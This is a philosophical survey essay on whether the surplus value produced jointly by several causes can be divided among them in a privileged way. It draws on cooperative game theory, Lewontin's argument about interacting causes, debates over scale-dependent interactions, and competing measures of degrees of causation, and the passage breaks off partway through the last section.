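# Whether any division of credit for joint value is privileged

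## What it means to divide the value of a joint product

When several things together produce a result, people often ask how much of it is due to each. Economists ask this about partners who share a profit, statisticians about the risk factors behind an illness, and philosophers about causes in general. The question is easy when the contributions simply add up, but hard when the ingredients are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The extra value then exists only because of the combination, and it is unclear whether any part of it belongs to one ingredient rather than another.

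On one view, the question is ill-posed because the combination produced the extra value and there are no separate portions to find. Others think there is an answer and look for it in a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, the order in which the causes acted, the purpose of the person asking, or general principles of division. Research continues even on the smallest case, with two causes. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new framework for two factors that are each either present or absent, where the harm has already happened and the task is to reason back to its causes.

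### A weekend with two ingredients

Suppose someone puts a number on each way of spending a free weekend. Going to the coast alone is worth 2, seeing an old friend at home is worth 1, taking the friend to the coast is worth 9, and doing neither is worth 0. The coast and the friend are the ingredients of the plan, a term that can also cover the players in a game or the causes of an event. The numbers could stand for money, lives saved, or how attractive the plan feels, which psychologists call its valence.

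A value function is a rule that gives a number v(S) to every set S of ingredients, including the empty set. With two ingredients there are four sets, so the whole function fits on one line:

v(nothing) = 0, v(coast) = 2, v(friend) = 1, v(coast and friend) = 9.

The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve by acting together. Manea (2017), in the lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, defines it this way, with the empty set worth zero. The economist Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, interpreted v(S) more strictly, as what a group can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He pointed out that using a single number for a group also presupposes that its members measure utility on one scale and can transfer it freely among themselves. The weekend example has a common scale, since one person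 does all the valuing, but it has no counterpart to free transfer, because the coast receives no winnings. This difference matters whenever an argument about players is applied to ingredients.

A value function is superadditive if separate sets of ingredients are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. The weekend passes, since 9 is more than 2 + 1. What an ingredient is worth when added to nothing is its stand-alone value, here 2 for the coast and 1 for the friend. The surplus is the value of the whole minus the sum of the stand-alone values:

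9 − 2 − 1 = 6.

If the coast and the friend together had been worth only 3, the surplus would have been zero and there would be little to argue about, because the coast would add 2 whether or not the friend came, and the friend would add 1 with or without the coast. Physics has real cases of this kind. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, opens by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. No such pair of laws gives the coast and the friend separate contributions that add up to the weekend's 6.

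### Why the two obvious measures fail to divide the 9

Stand-alone value is one natural measure of what an ingredient contributes. The other is removal loss, which is how much value is lost when the ingredient is removed from the whole. Removing the coast lowers the plan's value from 9 to 1, a loss of 8, and removing the friend lowers it from 9 to 2, a loss of 7.

Neither measure gives shares that add up to 9. The stand-alone values add up to 3, which leaves out the surplus of 6. The removal losses add up to 15, which is 6 too many because they count the surplus twice. With two ingredients, each removal loss equals that ingredient's stand-alone value plus the entire surplus: 8 = 2 + 6 for the coast and 7 = 1 + 6 for the friend.

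Overshooting has practical consequences for anyone who treats removal losses as credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses two donors, Alice and Bob, who can each give $1,000. If both give to the same charity, the world gains 15 units of utility, and each donor can say that all 15 depended on their gift, so the two claims add to 30. If they give to different charities, the world gains 20 and each donor's gift accounts for 10. A donor who tries to maximise personal impact, measured by removal loss, will prefer 15 to 10 and so help bring about the worse outcome. Crediting each donor with 7.5 in the joint case removes this incentive. The example shows that removal losses are a poor thing for people to maximise separately, but it doesn't show that each donor really produced 7.5, because a way of assigning credit can help people coordinate without measuring their true shares.

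Removal loss still correctly measures what would be lost without a contributor. If the friend cancels, the weekend is worse by 7. The only mistake is adding the 7 to the 8 and expecting a total of 9.

### The range that remains open

An allocation assigns a number to each ingredient as its credit. To count as a division of the 9, the credits must add up to exactly 9, a requirement that economists call efficiency. Suppose also that each ingredient keeps at least its stand-alone value. If x is the coast's credit, the friend gets 9 − x, and the two floors require x to be at least 2 and 9 − x to be at least 1. So x lies between 2 and 8. Writing k for the coast's share of the surplus, every permitted division has the form

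coast = 2 + 6k, friend = 1 + 6(1 − k), with k between 0 and 1.

Manea works through the same structure with two people who can split a dollar only if they agree, and who each get a fallback if they don't. Every split that gives each person at least their fallback is stable, meaning neither gains by walking away. If both fallbacks are zero, every split is stable.

For people, the threat to leave explains the floor. The coast cannot leave, so the floor for ingredients rests on a different argument: the coast would have supplied its 2 without the friend, so the friend has no claim on them. This argument can be disputed, because two days by the sea with an old friend may be a different experience from two days there alone, one that does not contain the solitary pleasure as a part. But giving up the floor only widens the range of candidate divisions, so anyone who doubts that there is a correct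 division can grant the floor without weakening their case.

Several simple rules, some of them everyday habits of thought, pick different points in the range. In *Dilemmas*, Carter describes one that the philosopher Derek Parfit examined, the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits two people who together save 100 lives with 50 each. For the weekend, it gives each ingredient 4.5.

| Rule | Coast | Friend | k |
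|---|---|---|---|
| Whole surplus to the friend | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Equal shares of the whole | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5/12 |
| In proportion to removal losses | 4.8 | 4.2 | 7/15 |
| Equal shares of the surplus | 5 | 4 | 1/2 |
| In proportion to stand-alone values | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Whole surplus to the coast | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The two extremes correspond to the two orders in which the parties can be added. If we start with the friend's visit and add the coast, the total rises from 1 to 9, so the coast seems to bring 8. If we start with the coast, the friend seems to bring 7. Ju, Borm and Ruys (2006), in *The consensus value*, object to calling such an increase the newcomer's "marginal contribution", arguing that the newcomer and those already present create it jointly. They start instead from equal division of the surplus, which they call the standard solution for two players. Their objection seems right as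 a description of the increase, but it gives less support to equal division. If the 6 is a joint creation, that is a reason to doubt that either party made 3 of it, so equal division needs some further ground, such as the equal footing of two parties who must both agree to a bargain.

People who favour equal division between two ingredients can still disagree when there are three. Suppose three people each own one glove, one left-hand and two right-hand, and a pair sells for 1 while a single glove sells for nothing. Three methods each divide the full 1 among the owners, but in different shares. Ju and colleagues extend the halving rule by splitting the surplus evenly between each newcomer and the group already formed, then averaging over all orders of arrival. This gives the left glove's owner 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The Shapley value, which averages what each owner adds over all orders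 of arrival, also halves the surplus when there are two owners, but here it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The third method chooses the only division from which no group of owners could gain by breaking away, which gives everything to the left glove's owner.

Better measurement would not determine k, because all four values of the weekend are already known, and any experiment that adds or removes ingredients would only reproduce one of them. Anything that determines k must come from outside the value function.

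### Being a cause and having a share

Both the coast and the friend were causes, since there would have been no weekend worth 9 if either had been missing. But that is true for every value of k, so it doesn't determine how much of the value belongs to each. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) says that most contemporary accounts treat causation as all or nothing, and argues against them that one thing can be more of a cause than another.

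Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject degrees of causation between particular events. They distinguish the claim that X was more of a cause of an effect than Z from the claim that X caused more of the effect, which is easily confused with it. In their example, from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, several people each tip ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of X's liquid reaches the water, but all except a drop of Z's evaporates. X caused more of the pollution, and we can say so without ranking X as more of a cause.

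In the lake example, the pollution can be divided among people because each litre can be traced to one of them. Six of the weekend's nine units can't be traced to a single source. Anyone who says that the coast caused more of the nine needs a way to assign those six, which is the same problem as choosing k.

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply to Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation can be useful even without one correct measure. Nutrition researchers, for instance, use competing scores for diet quality but still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. This is a reasonable defence of talking in degrees, but it doesn't support a unique k because it does not claim that any one measure is correct.

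### What "privileged" could mean

An allocation is privileged if it is correct for a reason other than convention or convenience. This definition covers claims of very different strength, and a good argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

The most ambitious claim is that the facts of the case alone settle the division. On this view, k is a fact about the weekend that we could discover. Two of the replies to the sceptic make this claim, at least in their bolder versions. One appeals to a baseline, the state of affairs with which we compare the actual one when we treat an ingredient as absent. If the friend was going to visit in any case, the baseline is a visit worth 1, the coast raised the value from 1 to 9, and k is 1. The other reply appeals to causal order, and holds that which ingredient came first, or brought the other about, decides which one counts as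 joining which. Both replies have to show that the facts of the case determine the baseline or the order. If the friend was certain to visit and the house at the coast was already paid for, there are two equally natural baselines, and they put k at opposite ends of the range.

The axiomatic approach aims to establish a different claim, that only one division meets conditions everyone must accept. Shapley reported that his value is the only single-outcome solution that satisfies simple postulates of symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Symmetry requires equal credit for ingredients with identical effects on every set, and additivity requires that the credits for the sum of two value functions equal the sum of the credits for each. The theorem is proven, but whether someone who rejects a postulate has made a mistake remains open. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains that a solution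 in this theory may predict what players will receive or recommend what they should receive, and it presents the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation. Such a recommendation could be a fair way to pay people without being a true account of who produced what.

The most modest claim is that a division can be the only correct answer to a stated question. The reply that credit is determined by the question asked makes this claim, and Baron and colleagues accept something close to it. In their example, one author of a paper had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. If asked who contributed more, Baron and colleagues would ask, "contributed more what?" Sometimes the context makes that clear, and the question then has an answer. They deny that any of these measures matters more than the others independently of a purpose.

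Modest claims of this kind are easy to defend in the weekend example. Someone who asks how the 9 divides between a visit that was going to happen anyway and the trip added to it should be told 1 and 8. Someone who asks how it divides between a trip already planned and the friend who came along should be told 2 and 7. These answers do not conflict, because they answer different questions. The modest claim is harder to defend when someone asks, without giving more context, which ingredient made the weekend so attractive. A defender must either find a more definite question behind the words or agree with the sceptic that the question, as it stands, has no answer.

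## The argument that jointly necessary causes have no separate shares

The best-known form of the sceptic's argument comes from genetics, where people had long asked how much of someone's height or intelligence is due to genes and how much to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the biologist Lewontin (2006) compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

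His general claim was that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. More data would not help. Only completely independent causes would allow it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Several causes together produced one effect.
2. The causes interacted, meaning that what each one did depended on whether the others were present.
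3. A cause's share of an effect is a part of the effect that this cause produced and the others did not.
4. An effect of interacting causes has no such parts.

If all four are true, none of the causes has a share. The weekend satisfies the first two, because adding the coast raises the value by 2 without a visit and by 8 with one. The definition of a share in premise 3 suits the question of who produced what, but not who deserves what. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which Lewontin supported mainly with examples.

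The example of one person mixing mortar and another laying bricks to build a wall suggests two reasons for thinking that jointly necessary causes have no separate shares. Mortar and bricks are different kinds of thing, so the problem may be that we have no suitable unit for comparing them. Or it may be that mixing mortar produces no wall unless someone also lays bricks. A common unit clearly isn't enough, since both materials can be measured in litres. A finished wall might be four-fifths brick by volume, which is a good way to divide its bulk, but it doesn't follow that the bricklayer is responsible for four-fifths of the wall's standing up.

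Lewontin did not think that statistics had solved the problem. Geneticists often use the analysis of variance, which starts from how far an individual lies above or below a population's average. It splits that distance into parts for the individual's genes, the environment and the interaction between them, plus a random remainder. Lewontin objected that this divides a deviation from an average instead of the height we asked about. The parts also change when the mix of genes or environments in the population changes, even if nothing about the individual does. He allowed one exception, when a change of genes makes the same difference in every environment. The effects are then additive, and the analysis does describe how the causes work.

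### Contribution and difference

Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988) offers an explanation of why some questions about shares have answers and others don't. He distinguishes how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made, two questions that people easily confuse.

When gravity and electricity act on a particle, gravity's contribution to the acceleration equals the difference that removing gravity would make. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone at 2, in the same direction. Gravity then contributes 3, and removing it lowers the acceleration by 3, from 5 to 2.

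Jane's height depends on both her genes and her environment. We can say how much difference her genes made if we specify which other genes she might have had and how tall she would then have grown in the same environment. The answer depends on the alternatives we choose, as Sober shows with a table of two populations. But the question of how much her genes contributed has no answer, because no part of her height came from genes acting without an environment.

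Sober also described what would have to be true for that question to have an answer. Suppose genes and environments worked by adding "height particles" to the body. If Jane had received, say, 100 particles from her genes and 70 from her environment, we could count them just as we count bricks. From cases like this he conjectured that, for us to ask how much each cause contributed, "the various causes must be commensurable in the way they produce their effects", meaning that their contributions can be measured in the same unit.

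Physics does not always provide one. In Sober's example of a cannon, the muzzle velocity and the angle of the barrel together determine how far the ball flies. On level ground and without air resistance, the distance is

v² sin(2θ) / g,

where v is the muzzle velocity, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. A ball that leaves the barrel at 100 metres per second and 45 degrees lands about 1,020 metres away. It makes no sense to ask how many of those metres came from the speed and how many from the angle. Since we know the law exactly, the difficulty can't be that the process is too messy or that we understand it too poorly.

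Sober argued, against Lewontin's exception for additive effects, that additivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for contributions to make sense. An example from Northcott (2006), *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, shows why it isn't sufficient. Northcott imagines three strains of corn and three fertilisers. The best strain with the best fertiliser grows to 145 cm. Each step down to a worse strain lowers the height by 5 cm whatever the fertiliser, and each step down to a worse fertiliser lowers it by 30 cm whatever the strain. These effects add perfectly, but they are only the effects of switching from one strain or fertiliser to another. They don't divide the 145 cm between genes and environment, because a plant lacking either one would have no height at all.

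The example of height particles shows why additivity isn't necessary for separate shares. Suppose a good diet causes Jane's genes to supply 100 particles, when they would have supplied only 80 with a poor diet. Her genes and environment then interact, because the effect of her genes depends on her environment. But we can still count the particles in her body and find that 100 came from her genes and 70 from her environment.

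This is a problem for premise 4 in the form Lewontin's argument needs, because the causes interact and yet their effect has separate parts. So a surplus does not prove that there are no shares. The values 0, 2, 1 and 9 are consistent with the weekend's pleasure coming in units that we could trace, 5 to the sea and 4 to the conversation. The sceptic has to add that the pleasure does not come in such units. That seems a safe assumption about the weekend, but it is a claim about how the pleasure comes about, and we cannot infer it from the value function.

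Even tracing the particles to their sources would not fully settle how to divide the credit. In Jane's case, 20 of the particles that her genes supplied exist only because she ate well. We can learn by counting that they came from her genes, but not whether her diet should get credit for them, which is the same sort of question that we began with.

### A common unit or an effect of one's own

Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, argued that Sober had identified the wrong condition. Northcott thinks what matters is whether a cause can produce some of the effect by itself, which he calls separability. Gravity and electricity can each accelerate a particle alone, but neither genes nor an environment can produce a plant alone. These examples can't decide between the two views, because gravity and electricity have both a common unit and separate effects, while genes and environment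 have neither. So Northcott constructed two cases in which only one of the two conditions holds.

In one of them, two chemicals on the early Earth will react only if they receive enough energy. A large cloud and a small cloud pass overhead, and each produces a bolt of lightning. Let the reaction need 10 units of energy, and let the bolts carry 7 and 4. Neither could trigger the reaction alone, but they strike together and it occurs. If we count the reaction as 1 and its absence as 0, the value function is

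v(neither) = 0, v(large bolt) = 0, v(small bolt) = 0, v(both) = 1.

Two bolts of lightning can be measured in the same unit, energy. Yet if a reaction needs both bolts, neither produces any of it alone and removing either prevents it, so there is no basis for ranking one above the other. Northcott rejects giving the larger bolt 7/11 of the credit for supplying 7/11 of the energy, because the effect in question is the reaction, which either happens or doesn't. If the effect were instead the voltage that the bolts induce in a wire, their contributions might well differ. Whether two causes are separable thus depends on which effect we ask about. For example, we can divide a wall's bulk between brick and mortar, but not its standing up.

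The other case involves a small dog on a windy heath. Its owner calls, and as the dog starts to come back, a huge gust blows it in the same direction. Suppose the call brings the dog 6 metres closer and the gust 3. There is no natural unit for comparing a call, which works through the dog's brain, with a gust, which pushes its body. But we can still say that the call had the larger effect, because we know how far the dog would have moved with either one alone.

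Only the dog example contradicts Sober's conjecture as he stated it. He made a common unit a necessary condition, so a case with a common unit but no separate contributions is not a counterexample. The dog example is one, unless distance counts as the common unit. Northcott reasonably excludes this, because any two causes of the same effect would then have a common unit. Northcott also doubts whether force is any better. If we can measure the forces of gravity and electricity only through the acceleration they produce, then the common unit in Sober's clearest case is also just a unit of the effect. Requiring a common unit would then rule out nothing, and separability would be the more useful test.

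The test is imprecise, though. Northcott first asks whether at least one of the causes can produce some of the effect alone, but then describes separable causes as ones that can each do so. In Lewontin's example, bricks stacked without mortar make a poor wall, but mortar alone can't make one at all, so the wall passes the weaker version of the test and fails the stronger one.

### The six units that neither test assigns

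The coast and the friend pass even the stronger test, since one is worth 2 alone and the other is worth 1. They arguably pass Sober's test as well, if both produce the same kind of satisfaction. But separability identifies only what each could have supplied without the other, which comes to 3 of the 9 units and leaves 6 unassigned. A common unit lets us state the 6 in the same terms as the 2 and the 1, but it doesn't show where they came from.

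The dog example hides this gap because the two effects add. If the dog ran faster with the wind behind it, the call and the gust together might bring it back 14 metres instead of 9. Either cause alone would still move it, so they would remain separable, but the extra 5 metres would belong to neither in particular. The original case shows that causes can have separate contributions without a common unit, but not that separable causes always divide the whole effect between them.

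Northcott could reply that he was asking when we can compare causes, and that here we can. In his later paper, the efficacy of a cause is the level of the effect with the cause minus the level with some stated alternative in its place. If the alternative is absence and the other ingredient is present, this is the removal loss, which is 8 for the coast and 7 for the friend. The coast is ahead by 1, as it is when we compare what each is worth alone. With two ingredients, these differences are always equal, because each removal loss contains the whole surplus, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. So there is a good sense in which the coast mattered more than the friend, and we can say so without deciding how to divide the surplus of 6.

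If credits must differ by exactly as much as removal losses do, the coast gets 5 and the friend gets 4, since only that pair differs by 1 and adds up to 9. But given that the credits add up to 9, this condition amounts to assuming that the two ingredients split the surplus equally. Someone who gives the whole surplus to the friend can accept that losing the coast would be worse by 1 and deny that the credits must differ by the same amount.

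Northcott does not take that step. He calculates that the genes of the 145 cm corn plant have an efficacy of 145 cm, because the plant would have had no height without them. Its environment also has an efficacy of 145 cm, since the plant would not have grown in interstellar space either. He answers the objection that these figures add up to more than the plant's height by pointing out that the two causes together also have an efficacy of 145 cm, so nothing receives credit for more than the total effect. His answer is correct because he never treats the separate efficacies as parts of a whole.

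He also uses the formula to deny that Sober's two questions are distinct. In an example from Sober, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot seems both all-important and unimportant. Counting Moriarty's death as 1 and his survival as 0, Northcott gets 1 − 0 = 1 if the alternative is that nobody shoots, and 1 − 1 = 0 if the alternative is that Watson does. Since one formula gives both results, he sees no need for a separate notion of contribution.

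The sceptic about shares doesn't have to take sides in this dispute. If Sober is right, the question of how much each ingredient contributed to the 6 has no answer. If Northcott is right, the meaningful questions are about efficacy, and efficacies aren't shares.

A more determined opponent might borrow from a related disagreement in biology. Biologists often say that in a given case natural selection was stronger than drift (the random fluctuation of gene frequencies in a finite population), or the reverse. Some philosophers hold that there is no fact about which was stronger. *Drift sometimes dominates selection, and vice versa* (2014) rejects their conclusion as contrary to biological practice, and treats drift as a deviation from what a probabilistic process would lead us to expect. Suppose we expected selection to raise the frequency of a gene from 50 to 55 per cent, and it actually reached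 62. On this approach it is natural to match 5 points with selection and 7 with drift. These add up to the total change of 12 only because selection is assigned all the change we expected and drift is assigned the rest. Chance and expectation can be separated in this way, but neither ingredient of the weekend is by nature the expected part or the departure from it.

Premise 4 therefore survives in a narrower form. If neither cause would have produced a certain part of an effect alone, and nothing about how that part arose traces pieces of it to one cause or the other, then no piece of it was produced by only one of them. This is hard to dispute. Opponents have a better chance of disputing premise 3, which defines a share as something a cause produced. Two business partners, for example, may each be entitled to half the profits even though neither made an identifiable half. But someone who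 rejects the definition for this reason is talking about entitlement rather than production, and still has to explain what makes one division correct.

### When the surplus depends on the scale

All of this takes for granted that there is a definite surplus of 6. Whether there is depends on what the numbers measure. Consider two ingredients with these values:

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Surplus |
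|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Logarithm to base 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Here having neither ingredient is already worth 1, so we measure each gain from there. On the original scale, the first ingredient adds 3, the second adds 1, and both together add 7, which leaves a surplus of 3. On the logarithmic scale, the corresponding gains are 2, 1 and 3, so there is no surplus. The surplus disappears because the first ingredient multiplies the value by 4 and the second doubles it, whether or not the other is present, and multiplying numbers corresponds to adding their logarithms.

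The logarithmic scale gives the first ingredient 2 units out of 3 and the second ingredient 1, but these are shares of three doublings and don't translate into shares of the original gain of 7. The first ingredient's two doublings add 3 if they take the value from 1 to 4, and 6 if they take it from 2 to 8. Anyone who wants to divide the 7 still has to choose between these figures or find a compromise.

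Psychologists have studied this kind of dependence because they often measure one thing to learn about another. An experiment may count the words people recall in order to study how much information their memory holds. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that such results mean little until we specify how the measured quantity relates to the underlying one. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The effects are equal when measured in speed and unequal when measured in time, even though both scales rank the four journeys in the same order of quickness.

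Their general result covers tables with two factors, each at two levels. If neither factor ever reverses the direction of the other's effect, some change of scale removes the interaction while preserving the order of the four values. No such change can remove it when there is a reversal, as when the friend improves a weekend at home but spoils one at the coast.

The weekend has no reversal. Its values in order are 0, 1, 2 and 9, and replacing them with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps the order and removes the surplus. So if the original numbers represent only how the person ranks the plans, the surplus of 6 comes from our choice of numbers.

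The lightning bolts differ because three of their four outcomes are the same (no reaction), so any rescaling must give those three the same number. On any scale, then, each bolt alone adds nothing and the two together add something. More generally, when two ingredients have a positive surplus and neither is worth less than nothing, we can rescale the surplus away if and only if each is worth something alone. This is the stronger version of Northcott's test. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when the causes are strictly necessary to each other. If each can do something alone, the sceptic must first show that the surplus isn't just a product of the scale.

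Sometimes a decision settles which scale to use. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), a guide for epidemiologists, describes a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 per cent in people with one genotype and from 4 to 10 per cent in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale. But 100 doses would cure 3 extra people in the first group or 6 in the second. Because the aim is to cure as many people as possible, percentage points are the right scale, and on that scale the drug and the second genotype have a surplus of 3 points.

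The choice of scale can even change the sign of the result. The tutorial reports lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11 per cent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. In percentage points, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2.99. In ratios, the joint effect is smaller than the product of the separate effects, since the two exposures together multiplied the risk by about 41 and the product is about 52.

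Knowing the mechanism can also favour one scale, though a different scale may suit the decision. Suppose a disease requires two independent stages, each with a probability of 1 per cent. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2 per cent, and another raises that of the second stage to 5 per cent. The risk of disease is then 0.01 per cent with neither exposure, 0.02 with the first, 0.05 with the second and 0.10 with both. Neither exposure changes the other's effect on its own stage, so the logarithmic scale, on which the surplus is zero, describes the biology better. But a health service counting patients would correctly find a surplus of 0.04 percentage points.

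The same example shows that the logarithmic scale helps little with an individual case. The tutorial calculates that people who would fall ill with only the first exposure, with only the second, or with neither can account for at most 0.08 of the 0.10 per cent. So at least 0.02 per cent of people would fall ill if they had both exposures but not otherwise. For such a person, the four outcomes follow the same pattern as in the lightning example. We can use a logarithmic scale to divide the population's risk between the exposures, but not to divide that person's illness, and Lewontin's argument was about individual events.

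When the numbers describe how attractive something is to someone, there may be no decision or known mechanism to settle the scale. The psychologist Birnbaum (1974) faced this problem when people rated how likeable someone described by two adjectives would be. The adjectives interacted, but a change of scale could have removed the interaction, so it might have come from the way people use rating scales. Birnbaum therefore also asked people to judge how much more likeable one hypothetical person was than another. The order of these judgements was inconsistent with any additive model, and Birnbaum concluded that the interactions were real and that researchers should not rescale them away.

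We could use the same method on the weekend. Suppose the person says that adding the coast to the friend's visit is a bigger improvement than adding it to an empty weekend. The surplus is the first improvement minus the second, so it is positive on every scale consistent with this judgement. Measuring its size would require finer comparisons, such as whether one improvement is four times the other, which people may not be able to make reliably.

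None of these ways of settling the scale divides the surplus, and the tutorial leaves it undivided. It describes a study of smoking and a genetic variant in 1,836 people with lung cancer and 1,452 without. About 1 per cent of the joint effect was due to the variant alone, 51 per cent to smoking alone, and 48 per cent to their interaction. The results list the interaction as a third component that belongs to neither factor.

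## Rival measures of causal contribution

Lewontin's argument still allows comparisons, since one can deny that the coast and the friend have separate shares of the surplus and still say that the coast mattered more. A second sceptical argument challenges even these comparisons. Philosophers have proposed many measures of what makes one thing "more of a cause" than another, and the measures give different results for the same cases. The sceptic concludes that if no measure is better than the others, nothing settles which ingredient was more of a cause, let alone by how much.

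### Necessity and sufficiency

Sartorio (2020) argued in *More of a Cause?* that degrees of causation are an illusion. She was writing about the ethics of war, where some philosophers hold that the more a person contributes to an unjust threat, the more harm others may do to that person to stop it, and that civilians are mostly immune because they contribute so little. This defence of civilians works only if causal contribution comes in degrees.

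In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio considers two ways of measuring causal contribution. A cause's degree of sufficiency is how close it comes to being enough for the effect, and its degree of necessity is how close it comes to being required for the effect. Sartorio uses a bean dish to show how the two measures can conflict. The cook uses black beans because they are the first in the pantry, though red or pinto beans would have done as well. The dish also calls for cilantro, and no other herb would give it the right taste. The beans have the higher degree of sufficiency because they are the larger ingredient, while the cilantro has the higher degree of necessity because it is irreplaceable. Sartorio finds no principled way to say which contributed more all things considered, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

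The example is weaker than it looks, because the two verdicts assume different alternatives to the black beans. Suppose the finished dish is worth 9, beans of any kind without cilantro are worth 5, and cilantro without beans is worth nothing. If the alternative is no beans, the black beans are ahead on both measures. They are worth 5 alone, against 0 for the cilantro, and removing them lowers the dish's value by 9, against 4 for the cilantro. If the alternative is red beans, replacing the black beans loses nothing, while removing the cilantro still loses 4. But then we should also judge sufficiency by starting with red beans. Switching to black beans adds nothing and adding cilantro adds 4, so the cilantro is ahead on both measures. The measures conflict only if we start with an empty pot to judge sufficiency but substitute red beans to judge necessity.

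Two ingredients can't produce a conflict once we fix all four values, because the difference between their removal losses equals the difference between their stand-alone values, as it did for the coast and the friend.

Necessity and sufficiency can rank two causes differently only if we use information that the value function does not contain, such as how common each cause is. Baron and colleagues give the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was closer to being necessary, because there could have been no fire without it, whereas a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. But lightning was closer to being sufficient, because it made this fire very likely, whereas forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. With three ingredients, the value function alone can produce a conflict. If the pot contains black beans, red beans and cilantro,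 and either kind of bean would do, then black beans are worth 5 alone and cilantro 0, but removing the black beans leaves the pot's value unchanged and removing the cilantro lowers it by 4.

Sartorio's other examples compare causes of different deaths. As Demirtas retells them, in one case you and many other people shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed. Your shot is sufficient for the death but not necessary. In the other, you shoot alone, but a bird slows your bullet so that it can no longer kill by itself. The bird also dislodges a boulder, which could not have killed alone either, and the bullet and the boulder together kill the victim. Here your shot is necessary but not sufficient. Sartorio admits to having no clear intuition about which shot contributed more.

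This conflict is harder to explain away, but it doesn't bear directly on how to divide the credit or blame for either death. The many shooters are in the same position, so any measure that treats like causes alike will rank them equally. Someone could say that each of ten shooters has a tenth of the responsibility for one death and leave open whether that is more or less than half of the responsibility for another.

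### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, combine necessity and sufficiency. They start from the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a legal test of whether something is a cause at all. An action passes if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without that action. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have done it. No single walker's effort was necessary or sufficient for the rescue. But any two of the efforts form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so all three walkers count as causes.

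An action either passes this test or fails it. To get degrees, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which each action is necessary and divide by the total of these counts for all the actions:

share of an action = (number of sufficient sets in which it is necessary) / (sum of these numbers over all actions).

Any two of the three walkers are enough to rescue the jogger, and so are all three together. No walker is necessary in the trio, but both are necessary in each pair, which makes six cases of necessity across the three pairs. Each walker accounts for two of the six, and so gets one third.

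Two jointly necessary causes get equal shares. In Northcott's example of two lightning bolts, the only sufficient set contains both bolts, and each is necessary in it, so each gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, even though their energies are 7 and 4. Braham and van Hees likewise say that when two voters with 35 and 20 votes carry a motion that needs 51, neither makes the larger causal contribution on that occasion.

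With more causes, the result depends on which sets we count. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five that adopts a proposal if its first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. Many legal theorists would count only minimal sets, which contain nobody superfluous. The first member alone forms one such set and each of the others belongs to three, so the first member gets 1/13 of the credit and the others get 3/13 each. That can't be right, because the first member can do alone what takes three of the others. Braham and van Hees therefore also count sets with superfluous members, which gives the first member 11/23 and the others 3/23 each. The Shapley value would give the first member 3/5 and the others 1/10 each. They reject it because it relies on additivity, and they see no reason why the credits in a combined causal structure should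 follow from the credits in its two component structures.

The result also depends on how we list the causes. Suppose one firm dumps two toxins in a river, another firm dumps a third, and the fish die only because all three are present. Each firm gets 1/2 if we count firms, but the first gets 2/3 and the second 1/3 if we count acts of dumping. Braham and van Hees prefer to count acts, partly because two culpable acts seem worse than one. They assume that each case has a single appropriate list of acts.

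The result depends heavily on that assumption. We can apply their method to the weekend by treating the surplus of 6 as an effect that needs both ingredients. Each then gets 3, so the coast has 5 in all and the friend has 4. But we could also describe the same weekend as having three ingredients, by splitting the coast into the sea and the sunshine, and suppose that the surplus needs all three. Each then gets 2, so the coast has 6 in all and the friend has 3.

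### Dividing by a total

Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, base their measure on sufficiency. In their main example, a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm, and neither the drunkenness nor the rain would have been enough without the other. The probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness but only 0.2 given the rain, since the rain would not have endangered a sober driver. Each cause's contribution is the probability of a crash given that cause, divided by the sum of the two probabilities, so the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 and the rain 0.18.

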